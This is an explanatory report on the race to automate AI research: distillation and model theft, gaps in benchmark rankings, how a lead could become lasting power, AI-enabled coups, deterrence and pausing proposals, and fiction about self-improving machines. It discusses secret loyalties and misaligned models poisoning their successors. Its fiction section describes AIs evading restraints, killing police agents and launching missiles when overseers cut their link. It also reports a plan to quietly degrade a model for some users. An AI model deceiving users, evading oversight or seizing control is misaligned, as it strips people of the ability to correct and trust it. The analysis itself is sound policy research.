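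A follower could close the gap at once by stealing the leader's model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief with enough chips could run the model immediately but would not know how to train its successor. For a company with its own researchers, stolen training code and experimental records might be worth more than the model itself. AI may also make break-ins cheaper. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

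### The dispute over distillation

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions, records the answers and trains its own model on them. This takes little data by the standards of AI training. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

Distillation works less well when the new model is much smaller. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 per cent. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 per cent. Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than in general use, and they probably still need reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a follower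 needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

American companies have objected to rivals distilling their models. Google alleged that one actor had prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times to find out how it worked so well, according to Fast Company Middle East. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Companies also distil their own models, as OpenAI does with its larger models to make "mini" versions.

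Views differ on how much distillation helps followers catch up. Epoch AI considers it probably the most compelling explanation of how developers with little compute could keep up. Nathan Lambert thinks the amount of data MiniMax may have collected through distillation could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. The USCC instead credits China's open ecosystem. It says most Chinese companies publish their models, which lets them innovate close to the frontier despite a shortage of compute.

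Epoch AI's rough estimate is compatible with both views. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs to a third, a tenfold disadvantage shrinks to about 3.3-fold, which closes about half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. A fivefold saving would close 70 per cent of it. Distillation could therefore be the largest single factor even if much of the catching up comes from the companies' own algorithms and other kinds of copying. But the evidence comes from only a few models and benchmarks.

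### If AI replaces staff and the best models stay internal

Automation would weaken hiring from leading companies more than it would weaken the other ways followers catch up. Someone who leaves a company where agents ran the experiments may have seen only summaries of the work, and rivals would have fewer departing staff to hire. Companies might also publish less if they employ fewer human researchers, who press for publication partly to advance their careers.

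Keeping the best models internal would weaken distillation, since rivals could not collect their answers. It would also make results harder to reproduce. Competitors built reasoning models quickly because OpenAI had shown publicly that they worked, and they would not have that evidence for a new method that a company used only internally.

If a company uses each new model for three months before releasing it, and followers need four months after the release to match it, the followers are seven months behind the company's internal models. If the company waits nine months instead, the followers are thirteen months behind, even though they copy as quickly as before.

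A company can also sell a model but limit how rivals use it. According to *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second*, a news digest from June 2026, Anthropic had planned to make Claude Fable 5 perform worse for people using it to develop competing AI, without telling them. The company dropped the plan after it proved controversial.

Other ways of catching up could become more effective. AI agents leave their instructions, code and results in files, so a single break-in could yield knowledge that used to be spread across many employees. Followers can also use their own agents to reproduce known results. Agents do best when the goal is clear, and reproducing a result is a much clearer goal than finding a new one.

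### How exchange could accelerate the whole field

Several developers that could not sustain acceleration alone might do so together, as *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows with a mathematical model. For a single developer, the model uses a ratio much like Cunningham and colleagues' test. The ratio compares how much each gain in capability raises later research productivity with how quickly further progress gets harder. If it is above 1, gains compound from one development cycle to the next.

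With several developers, the model also includes how much each one's gains help the others. In an example with two identical companies, a gain of 1 at either company later brings a further gain of 0.7 at the same company and 0.4 at its rival. If they exchange nothing, a gain of 1 is followed by gains of 0.7, then 0.49, then 0.34. If they do exchange, and both start with a gain of 1, each gets 0.7 from its own work and 0.4 from its rival's, so each company's next gain is 1.1, the one after is 1.21, and the gains keep growing.

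For two companies with the same internal ratio a, the combined ratio is

a + √(b × c)

where b and c measure how much each company's gains help the other. (For larger groups, the paper uses the spectral radius, a standard measure of how fast gains multiply in a network.) If either b or c is zero, the second term disappears. A follower that only copies therefore cannot push the pair over the threshold, however fast it copies, because the leader has to learn something in return. With 0.4 in one direction and 0.05 in the other, the combined ratio is only 0.84.

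The paper simulates three arrangements and measures how long each takes to reach human-level AI and then superintelligence. For illustration, it sets these thresholds at 50 and 80 per cent of the way to a ceiling on capability.

| Arrangement | Research effort | Feedback delay | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories, little exchange | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
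| Open ecosystem, strong exchange | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition, uneven exchange | 1.2 | 1.0 years | 9.0 | 4.5 |

In the closed arrangement, the leading laboratory is exactly at the threshold on its own, while every developer in the open ecosystem starts below that threshold. The open ecosystem also has less research effort and a longer delay, so its faster second stage must come from exchange. But according to the paper, all its strategic parameters are illustrative, and existing evidence cannot separate the strength of the feedback from the difficulty of further progress. The numbers are not forecasts, but they show that a leader that cuts off exchange could widen its lead while slowing both its own progress and everyone else's.

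### The gaps in public rankings

The top American developers were very close in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within about a week, according to Hong (2026) in an Epoch AI article on how well the two models handle real work. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon not far behind. But Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on their test of 206 professional tasks, although they consider it bad at software engineering.

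The best model overall is not necessarily the best for AI research. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the earlier GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. But Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, 167 to 164, so it may have been the better tool for the engineering side of AI research.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag would be six months if the open model had to have a higher estimated score rather than a statistically similar one. The average capability gap was 8 points on the index, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11.

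Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that, up to December 2025, Chinese models were an average of 7 months behind, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The best open-weight models now come mostly from China, so this comparison overlaps with the one between open and closed models. The Chinese lag may look longer than the open-weight lag partly because American companies such as Meta also released strong open models in the earlier years.

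| Comparison | Date of data or report | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed, overall | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed, overall | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed, visual reasoning | September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed, cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
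| Chinese and American, overall | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months | Epoch AI |

Other estimates are similar. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. In May, Anthropic's Dario Amodei put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous ones. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts his estimate with a model Moonshot released ten weeks later that rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. But a model can do well on general benchmarks and still trail in cyber attacks. Epoch AI's October figure, for a Chinese model, is at the lower end of Amodei's range.

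The choice of benchmark can also be political. The online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* is about a May 2026 US government evaluation that relied partly on private tests. One commenter concluded that DeepSeek had tuned its model for public benchmarks, but added that a less charitable reader might object to tests that only the US government could run.

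A follower's measured lag depends on the method of comparison, because companies release models at intervals instead of improving them smoothly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that matching a follower to the nearest model above or below it gives different lags, and prefers to compare smooth trend lines. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the Epoch index in April 2026, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). It was more than eight months behind if we count from GPT-5, but five months behind if we count from Gemini 3 Pro.

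Percentages are even harder to interpret, because a small percentage gap can represent months of progress. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 per cent between the top American and Chinese models, citing Stanford's AI Index. On the Epoch index, the 8-point gap between open and closed models is only about 5 per cent of the leader's score. But the best score rose by about 9 points between August 2025 and April 2026, so the gap equals about seven months of progress at the frontier.

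### Whether the gaps have grown

Public measurements do not show that the gap clearly widened as companies automated more of their research. The average lag of open-weight models rose from three months to four, and the capability gap rose from about 7 points to 8. The confidence interval for the newer capability gap includes 7, so the change could be noise. The data also end in May, before the summer's strongest open models were released. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that almost nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding tasks as the models that made Anthropic rich.

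AI models now hold first place for less time. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its index for about a year from March 2023, while the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months. Companies now release models more often and can take turns in first place, so shorter leads do not prove that the companies have become more equal.

Epoch AI still expects automation to favour companies with more compute, since they can run more automated researchers. In April 2026 it called the benefit "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though it thought this would probably change within a few years. The leaders could then pull away even if the ratio of their compute to the followers' stayed the same. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening. If it is, automation may not be the cause, because American companies are also adding chips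 faster than Chinese ones can under export controls.

### Models that outsiders cannot use

Public rankings may understate a lead because they leave out unreleased models. Epoch AI warns that its figures may understate how far open models trail, partly because leading developers do not always release their most capable systems, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

The same applies to rankings of companies. Suppose two companies release equally capable models on the same day, but one has used its model internally for six months and the other for one month. A ranking would show a tie. The best score on the Epoch index rose by about 20 points between November 2025 and November 2026. At that pace, the first company would be about 8 points ahead in its internal work. If progress were twice as fast, it would be about 17 points ahead. Rankings can also exaggerate a lead, since a company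 that releases every model immediately looks better than a rival that holds its models back.

The models that companies use internally matter most for recursive self-improvement because they do the research. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use new systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research before anyone outside noticed. Current reporting laws either do not adequately cover internal use or do not specify what companies must measure. Even METR, which saw the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, could not publish most of its strongest evidence.

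Some outsiders can use unreleased models that others cannot. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that the start-up PSI used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a 2008 conjecture in quantum computing on the third day of its attempt. Researchers without that model cannot try the same method on their own problems, or tell how much of the success came from the model and how much from PSI's own system.

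Governments can restrict access to a model without reducing what its developer knows. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos from all users after the US government intervened. Anyone comparing the models available that week would have underestimated what the company could build. For a fairer comparison, regulators would need to know when each company's staff began using a model and how well it scored at the time. METR used such internal dates for Anthropic, but comparing companies would require them from every frontier developer.

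## How a technical lead could become lasting power

A technical lead gives its owner power over others only if the owner can turn it into something others cannot match or resist, such as weapons, wealth or control of an institution. Anthropic had some of the best AI models when it withdrew Fable and Mythos in June 2026, but it still had to give way to the US government.

The extreme case is what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, in which an actor's technological and other advantages would suffice for complete world domination. An actor might have such an advantage and never use it. Other advantages, such as an army, an industrial base or allies, could make up for a modest technical lead, and an actor without them might fail to exploit a large lead.

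### The steps from better AI to power

Better AI has little effect on the outside world until people use it widely. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), therefore treats the quality of AI separately from how widely it is used. In the report's basic formula, a country whose technology is twice as productive earns no more than a rival with twice as much human and AI labour at work.

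Military research offers a faster route to power. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a state's modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace, where a new attack needs no new factory. But defenders can use the same AI. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic security programme, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Repairing them then became the slow part of the work. Early access therefore helps defenders if they get it before attackers do and have time to make the repairs. Defence is harder in biology, because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

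Economic growth is a slower route to lasting power. A country that earns more from AI can buy more chips, use more AI and earn still more, until its rivals cannot afford to compete. An actor could also take control of an existing institution by persuading its key decision-makers or replacing the people whose cooperation its leaders need.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals, logistics and alliances also matter. This is a good objection to treating today's gaps of a few months as decisive. It is weaker in the case of an intelligence explosion, because the leader's AI might improve manufacturing and logistics too. Even then, Chan and colleagues acknowledge, scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory approval would take time. Bauschard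 also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh everything else.

### RAND's model of rival blocs

Sytsma's model tracks the gaps between two economies, a leader and a follower, in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much computing hardware they have. A fourth gap, in ordinary capital such as factories and equipment, matters when investment responds slowly.

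If hardware is plentiful, two equations decide whether the leader's advantage lasts. In simplified notation,

dT/dt = b·D − a·T

dD/dt = c·T − d·D

T is the gap in technology between the leader and the follower, and D is the gap in deployment. Both are zero when the two sides are equal. The follower catches up in technology at rate a and in deployment at rate d. The number b measures how much the deployment gap widens the technology gap, because a leader that uses its AI widely learns how to improve it. The number c measures how much the technology gap widens the deployment gap, because better AI is worth using more widely. If a and d are both positive, the gaps close when a × d is greater than b × c and widen when a × d is smaller.

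In an example that Sytsma calls a "scaling wall", a and d are 0.25, b is 0.05 and c is 0.1. The catch-up effect (ad = 0.0625) is larger than the feedback (bc = 0.005), so the lead disappears. In the "development flywheel" example, a and d are 0.2 while b and c are 0.9. The feedback (0.81) is now larger than the catch-up effect (0.04), so the lead grows even though the follower keeps copying. In an intelligence explosion, a lead in technology widens by itself, so a is negative and the follower can't catch up however weak the other feedback is.

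Sytsma calls a self-reinforcing lead of this kind a decisive economic advantage. It is a weaker idea than Bostrom's, because a much richer country cannot necessarily coerce a poorer one.

When hardware is scarce, a country can use only as much AI as its chips can run. The lead then widens only if b × m is greater than a × (h − m), where m measures how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware and h measures how fast the follower catches up in hardware. In Sytsma's "stable gap" example, b is 0.2, c is 0.4, m is 0.05, and a, d and h are all 0.15. With plentiful hardware, the lead would widen because b × c (0.08) is greater than a × d (0.0225). With scarce hardware, it slowly closes because b × m (0.01) is less than a × (h − m) (0.015).

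A chip shortage can therefore protect a follower, but not if the leader invests enough. Raising m from 0.05 to 0.07 in the same example, which roughly means spending 7 instead of 5 per cent of national income on AI infrastructure each year, reverses the result to 0.014 against 0.012 in favour of widening. The shortage then protects the leader, which can afford to expand when its rival can't.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values and gave the leader a head start of between 3 and 24 months. The lead closed in about 21 per cent of them. In about half, the leader had a hundred times the follower's income within twenty years. If a leader that rich spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would spend as much in one year as the follower earned in ten. Longer head starts made such gaps more common, but had almost no effect on how often the lead closed.

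These percentages are a poor guide to how likely dominance is, because Sytsma chose the range for *a* so that five-eighths of the possible values were negative, and in the model a negative value guarantees that the lead widens. Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, all but 82 had this built-in intelligence explosion. Among the roughly 1,500 simulations without one, the lead closed in more than half and reached a hundredfold gap in about 5 per cent. A country could therefore gain lasting dominance through deployment and investment alone, but this rarely happens in the model.

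The simulations also tested whether a follower could still respond with either of two policies once the leader had five times its income. "Denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, which makes it harder for the leader to turn income into hardware. "Containment" uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap.

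| Cause of the widening lead | Medium denial | Strong denial | Strong containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion present | 6.2% | 11.5% | 0.8% |
| Deployment and investment only | 67.5% | 92.8% | 19.3% |

Acting earlier helped against an intelligence explosion, but even strong, early denial prevented only about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps. A real follower might also be unable to deny the leader anything, since it would need to control part of the leader's supply chain.

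Some of the model's assumptions exaggerate the danger. It assumes that the rate of catching up stays the same however large the gap gets. Sytsma notes that if copying became more effective as there was more to copy, the gap would become very large but would not grow endlessly. The model also leaves out alliances. However, it understates the danger by assuming that both sides can deploy advanced AI reliably and keep it under control.

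### Which type of explosion concentrates power

Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, in software, chip technology and chip production, and the differences between them affect who would be in charge. The percentages in the table are Forethought's rough estimates of how likely progress would be to accelerate, before allowing for regulation or conflict.

| What AI has to improve | Who would control the explosion | Concentration of power | Chance of acceleration |
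|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms | Potentially a single company | about 50% |
| Software and chip technology | The same owners, with indirect influence for chip suppliers | More widely spread | about 75% |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | Also mining, construction and energy companies | Most widely spread | about 90% |

In a software explosion, the leader needs almost nothing new from anyone else, because it already has its chips and AI systems have replaced most of its researchers. Suppliers could refuse to sell it more chips, but the refusal would take effect too slowly. Forethought estimated in 2025 that it took about a year to make as many AI chips as already existed, so a company that went through the explosion in a few months would rely mostly on chips it already had. If each round of progress instead required better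 chip-making machines, the companies and governments behind those machines could demand something in return for supplying them.

This concentration of power might be temporary. A company with superhuman software would still need factories to make weapons or robots, and would then depend on suppliers it had briefly been able to ignore. To keep its power, it would have to use its software lead to gain control over those suppliers before it needed them, for example through cyberattacks or with the help of a government.

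A wider spread of power would not necessarily favour democracies. Forethought thinks authoritarian countries might go through the industrial stage faster, partly because they may be able to invest a larger share of their income.

### Coups by small groups

Forethought also sees a risk that the heads of the leading AI project could use AI to carry out a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the full argument. Anyone who seizes a state today needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems did those jobs, a small group could seize power without that cooperation.

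A head of government could openly replace officials with AI systems that obey one person instead of the law. Company insiders could train a secret loyalty into AI systems that the government or the army later adopts. Or a small group could keep the best systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and persuade better than anyone who might oppose it.

Secret loyalties are the most troubling of these when AI builds AI. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could "poison" the development of its successors. A system with a secret loyalty could do the same, so auditors might have to examine both a model and the models that built it.

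The main objection is that governments can intervene. A company has no army, its data centres are large and easy to find, and officials can order it to shut them down. A coup by a company alone is therefore hard to imagine unless its systems had already spread through the government and the armed forces. Government intervention offers no protection against a coup by a president or a general, who already commands the forces that would intervene and lacks only enough willing subordinates. How soon AI could fill the role of those subordinates depends on how much of the army and police a country automates. As long as armed force depends mostly on people, soldiers can refuse orders even if every ministry runs on AI.

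Chan and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems to follow the law, buying AI tools that strengthen the checks between branches of government, and publishing key information about the systems that governments use. They stress that these safeguards can take years to establish. A legislature that waited until the executive had automated its staff might be too late to impose them.

### Deterrence and sabotage between states

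Rival states might not wait for a leader to become dominant. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state bids for AI dominance, others can sabotage the attempt, first through covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, in the extreme, through physical attacks on its data centres, so no state should expect such a bid to succeed.

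Frontier AI depends on huge data centres that are hard to hide and easy to damage, which makes the threat credible. Nuclear-armed states also have their existing deterrent. A state with an economy a hundred times larger than a rival's could not protect its cities from the rival's missiles unless it had also used AI to find a way to disable them or shoot them down.

But deterrence works only if rivals know when to act. Nuclear tests and missile silos are visible, whereas an intelligence explosion could begin inside a company without any change visible to satellites. A state might strike too late, or attack a harmless project because it feared the worst. Fast progress would make mistakes more likely, because officials would have less time to check their information. Rivals would also have to repeat any sabotage if the leader kept copies of its models and code elsewhere.

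Chan and colleagues see preemptive action as one of the dangers of an intelligence explosion, but they suggest that countries clarify whether and how they would deter another country from scaling up automated research. A clear threshold would reduce the chance of war by misunderstanding, but it would be hard to define because the same data centre can run a chatbot one day and automated researchers the next.

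### Reporting, access and a joint project

Mandatory reporting would have the smallest direct effect on who leads. Chan and colleagues want frontier companies to tell governments and outside auditors how much of their research is done by AI, how fast their algorithms improve and what holds progress back. Sytsma would also track how quickly AI use spreads and how much profit is reinvested in hardware, since these can show that a lead has begun to reinforce itself. Much of this reporting is currently voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on its own automation and encouraged competitors to do the same, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026).

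If only one company reports, it gives its rivals information and gets none in return, which is a reason to require all of them to report. The reports could still help companies that are behind if they revealed which methods worked. Confidential reports to a regulator would reduce that risk, but the public and other countries would not see them. A frightened rival state might prefer an accurate reported figure to its own guess, or it might treat the figure as a reason to act.

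Wider access to frontier systems spreads their benefits more directly. If a leader sells access to its best model, other companies and governments can defend themselves with it, and small groups can do research they could not otherwise afford, but the leader still owns the model and collects the revenue. Publishing the model's weights would do more to help rivals catch up, but it would also let criminals and hostile states remove the safeguards, and nobody could undo the release. Chan and colleagues make a narrower proposal to give citizens and civil society timely access to systems that can detect and contest unlawful uses of AI. Courts, journalists and opposition parties could then check a powerful actor even if the same developers kept building the best models.

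A single joint project, such as the multinational laboratory that some researchers proposed in 2023, would end the race among its members. If it included both the United States and China, it would have few serious rivals and could go slowly. A purely American project would pool the leading developers' chips and knowledge and widen the gap with China, which would give China a stronger motive for sabotage. Either version would also put the most powerful AI in one place, which would increase what insiders could gain from a coup.

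### Speed limits and pauses

The proposals that got the most attention in late 2026 would slow the leaders down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that recursive self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI. He thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. With current models, he argues, an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for safety research.

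Under the plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, after which democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei turned the plan into principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

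Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post on the second essay, that Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Such a wait sets a minimum generation time, so its effect grows as the feedback loop speeds up. The table holds everything else constant. Its last column shows how long a rival that did not wait would take to close a six-month lead if each round otherwise took three months and the leader made no progress while waiting.

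| Wait before each new model helps | Rounds a year, if each otherwise takes three months | Rounds a year, if each otherwise takes one month | Time for the rival to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 12 | never |
| 14 days | 3.5 | 8.2 | almost 4 years |
| 60 days | 2.4 | 4 | 15 months |
| 90 days | 2 | 3 | 12 months |

The last column overstates how much the leader would lose by waiting, because its staff could keep working with older models. A rival that depended on copying the leader would slow down as well. Still, a wait long enough to matter for safety is also long enough for a company to lose its lead if competitors don't wait too. Anthropic can absorb a 14-day wait by itself, but few companies would volunteer to wait 90 days.

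If a common limit delayed every frontier developer equally, none would gain much time on another, but the gap in capability between them would shrink because the same lag in months would cover less progress. This would make it harder for one company to pull away from the rest, whether or not the limit improved safety.

Slowing down is harder when the rival is in another country. If the United States stopped AI development for a year or two while China continued at full speed, it would lose more than the seven-month average lead that Epoch AI measured up to the end of 2025. At half its current pace, it would lose that lead in about fourteen months. Amodei says coordinated pacing need not end the United States' lead, but he would also keep the export controls that limit China's supply of chips. Chinese officials might reasonably object to accepting a limit on their pace from a country that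 was also trying to hold them back.

In an essay quoted in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei argues that both sides would give up "relatively little strategic advantage" by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". The essay compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side with its deterrent. The comparison works if neither side expects to win outright, but a state that believes the first intelligence explosion will decide everything has much more to gain by cheating.

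Anthropic has made a broader offer to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably do the same. Anthropic argues that a company that paused alone would only change who was in front, and that everyone could be less safe if the least careful developers caught up. The offer depends on a verification system that does not yet exist. Training runs are much easier to conceal than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. An agreement would also have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. The United States and the Soviet Union solved similar problems for some nuclear missiles, but they needed decades to build the methods and the trust.

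Anthropic gives up nothing until others accept the offer, and it had a commercial interest in being seen as the responsible developer. The offer could still help bring about an agreement, because a rival that wants a pause now knows that one competitor has publicly promised to join.

### Where companies and governments stand

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to admit outside evaluators too and said the company did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI also supports mandatory national safety requirements, but other technology leaders objected to the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

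None of this is a general pause. Amodei wrote in November that stopping AI development was infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. He also admits to a tension in Anthropic's strategy. A company has more influence over its competitors' safety practices when it is ahead, but staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

The US government has supported outside scrutiny more readily than a slowdown. President Trump pushed back against the companies' call to slow down in September, and ABC News reports that the White House does not want to lose its edge over China. According to Amodei, the later White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators across the industry. The United States and China have also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help prevent a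 war caused by a misunderstanding but does not limit how fast either country builds AI.

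## Recursive self-improvement in fiction

Writers imagined machines that build better machines decades before anyone argued formally for an intelligence explosion. Their stories can't show whether one would happen, because the author decides how every step turns out. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) uses speculative fiction as a source of hypotheses, but no step of its argument rests on a story. Stories do show which versions of the idea people find easy to imagine. The stories differ most in who builds the machine, how fast it improves, whether it has rivals and who holds power at the end.

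### Machines that design their successors

In John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932), published 33 years before Good's essay on the ultraintelligent machine, machines improve by deliberate design, each building the next. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a history of such ideas, places the story after works by Samuel Butler, George Eliot and S. Fowler Wright. Wright's *Automata* (1929) warned that machine evolution could have unpredictable consequences.

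In 2538, an alien fleet attacks Earth, where people live off the work of thinking machines. The machines put six centuries of science into a new brain, F-1, which they build in a day. F-1 soon builds F-2, which has a larger memory and a better energy source, and F-2 takes F-1 apart because "my type is better". Within days F-2 has built a power plant nearly 500 feet high and used it to create a being of pure force, which sends the aliens home. By then the aliens have killed everyone on Earth except two scientists.

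F-1 gets its crucial idea from Roal, one of those scientists, who makes a guess about the hydrogen atom that F-1 then works out. In Campbell's story, people make quick, illogical leaps of imagination, while machines reason tirelessly. Many of the AI researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues made a similar distinction.

Campbell also imagined a successor that turns on its maker. F-2's first being of force announces that it can exist alone, then attacks. F-2 survives because it still controls the power plant, and the second being it creates is friendly. Campbell doesn't explain why the two beings differ, which a developer would need to know if its AI systems were building their own successors.

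Isaac Asimov's *The Last Question* (1956) depicts recursive self-improvement without an intelligence explosion. In 2061, technicians look after Multivac, a computer that adjusts and corrects itself because no human could do it quickly enough. In the far future, people have no part in the work, and "each Universal AC designed and constructed its successor". Each spends a million years or more collecting the data it needs to build a better computer. A later machine, the Cosmic AC, has been collecting data for a hundred billion years. It has no rivals, and human minds eventually merge with it. After the universe has died, it works out how to start another.

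In Asimov's story, what Ord calls the generation time gets longer. Campbell's machines do in days what takes Asimov's machines trillions of years, so the idea of a machine designing its successor does not by itself imply any particular speed.

### Rival states and restrained machines

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the scientist Charles Forbin leads a government project to build Colossus, a computer that controls North America's nuclear weapons, while the Soviet government builds a similar one called Guardian. The two computers start to exchange information and, according to SFFWorld's review, soon develop mathematics beyond human knowledge. Forbin's team tries to stop or slow the process, but the computers link themselves into a single machine, according to EBSCO's plot summary.

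The film version shows the effect on the race more clearly. Colossus brings its Soviet counterpart up to speed, according to an essay in Strange Horizons, so the American lead disappears. When the two governments cut the link between the machines, the machines launch missiles, and the governments hastily restore it (SF Encyclopedia, *Colossus the Forbin Project*). Jones anticipated the mutual acceleration in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* by sixty years, although his computers choose to cooperate over their owners' objections.

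Colossus can take power without a technological lead because people have already put it in charge of the missiles, but it still needs people to improve it. At the end of the novel, it announces that it controls the world and orders Forbin to build a more advanced computer on the Isle of Wight.

In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981), the American military builds a long series of strategic computers. The latest, Golem, loses interest in war and lectures to scientists instead. In one lecture, it describes intelligence as a series of levels separated by gaps, which a mind must cross without knowing whether it will survive. A more advanced computer, Honest Annie, ignores people altogether, and Golem eventually falls silent too. Neither machine tries to rule anyone. The gaps between levels of intelligence resemble the possibility that self-improvement could stall until a system found a different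 design, but Lem presents them as philosophy and gives no way to measure them.

In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), a police force named after Turing oversees machine intelligence. Companies may own intelligent machines, but the police will destroy any that starts working out how to make itself smarter. A family company owns two AIs, Wintermute and Neuromancer. Wintermute secretly hires a hacker and other criminals to remove the restraints that keep the two apart, and kills the police agents who arrest the hacker. The two AIs merge, but the world looks much the same afterwards.

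In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, the law bans AI from improving itself but leaves other AI legal. Amodei's proposed speed limits make a similar distinction. Gibson also describes how a machine might get around such a rule by paying people to break it. The novel is not evidence of how likely this is, but a regulator could reasonably test for it.

### Private projects and whole economies

Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel published online in 2002, comes closest to the picture of one inventor and one machine. A programmer called Lawrence builds Prime Intellect to obey Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid it to let a human come to harm. Prime Intellect discovers that a strange physical effect in its chips lets it alter matter at a distance. It uses the effect to improve itself, and in a single night becomes powerful enough to remake the world. People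 can no longer die, even if they want to. Nobody else is competing to build such a machine, and Lawrence loses control of it almost at once.

The acceleration depends entirely on the invented physics, which lets Prime Intellect make new chips without a factory and find out what works without long experiments. Otherwise, it would face the same delays as any other developer.

In Greg Egan's "Crystal Nights" (2008), a billionaire named Daniel Cliff breeds intelligent beings by evolution in a simulated world that runs much faster than ours, killing vast numbers of them to speed up the process. He hopes to benefit from their inventions, but they learn enough about the physics of the outside world to escape into a universe of their own. Owning the computer does not give Cliff control over what runs on it. The plot also addresses the ethics of the research, which most arguments about the speed of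 self-improvement leave out.

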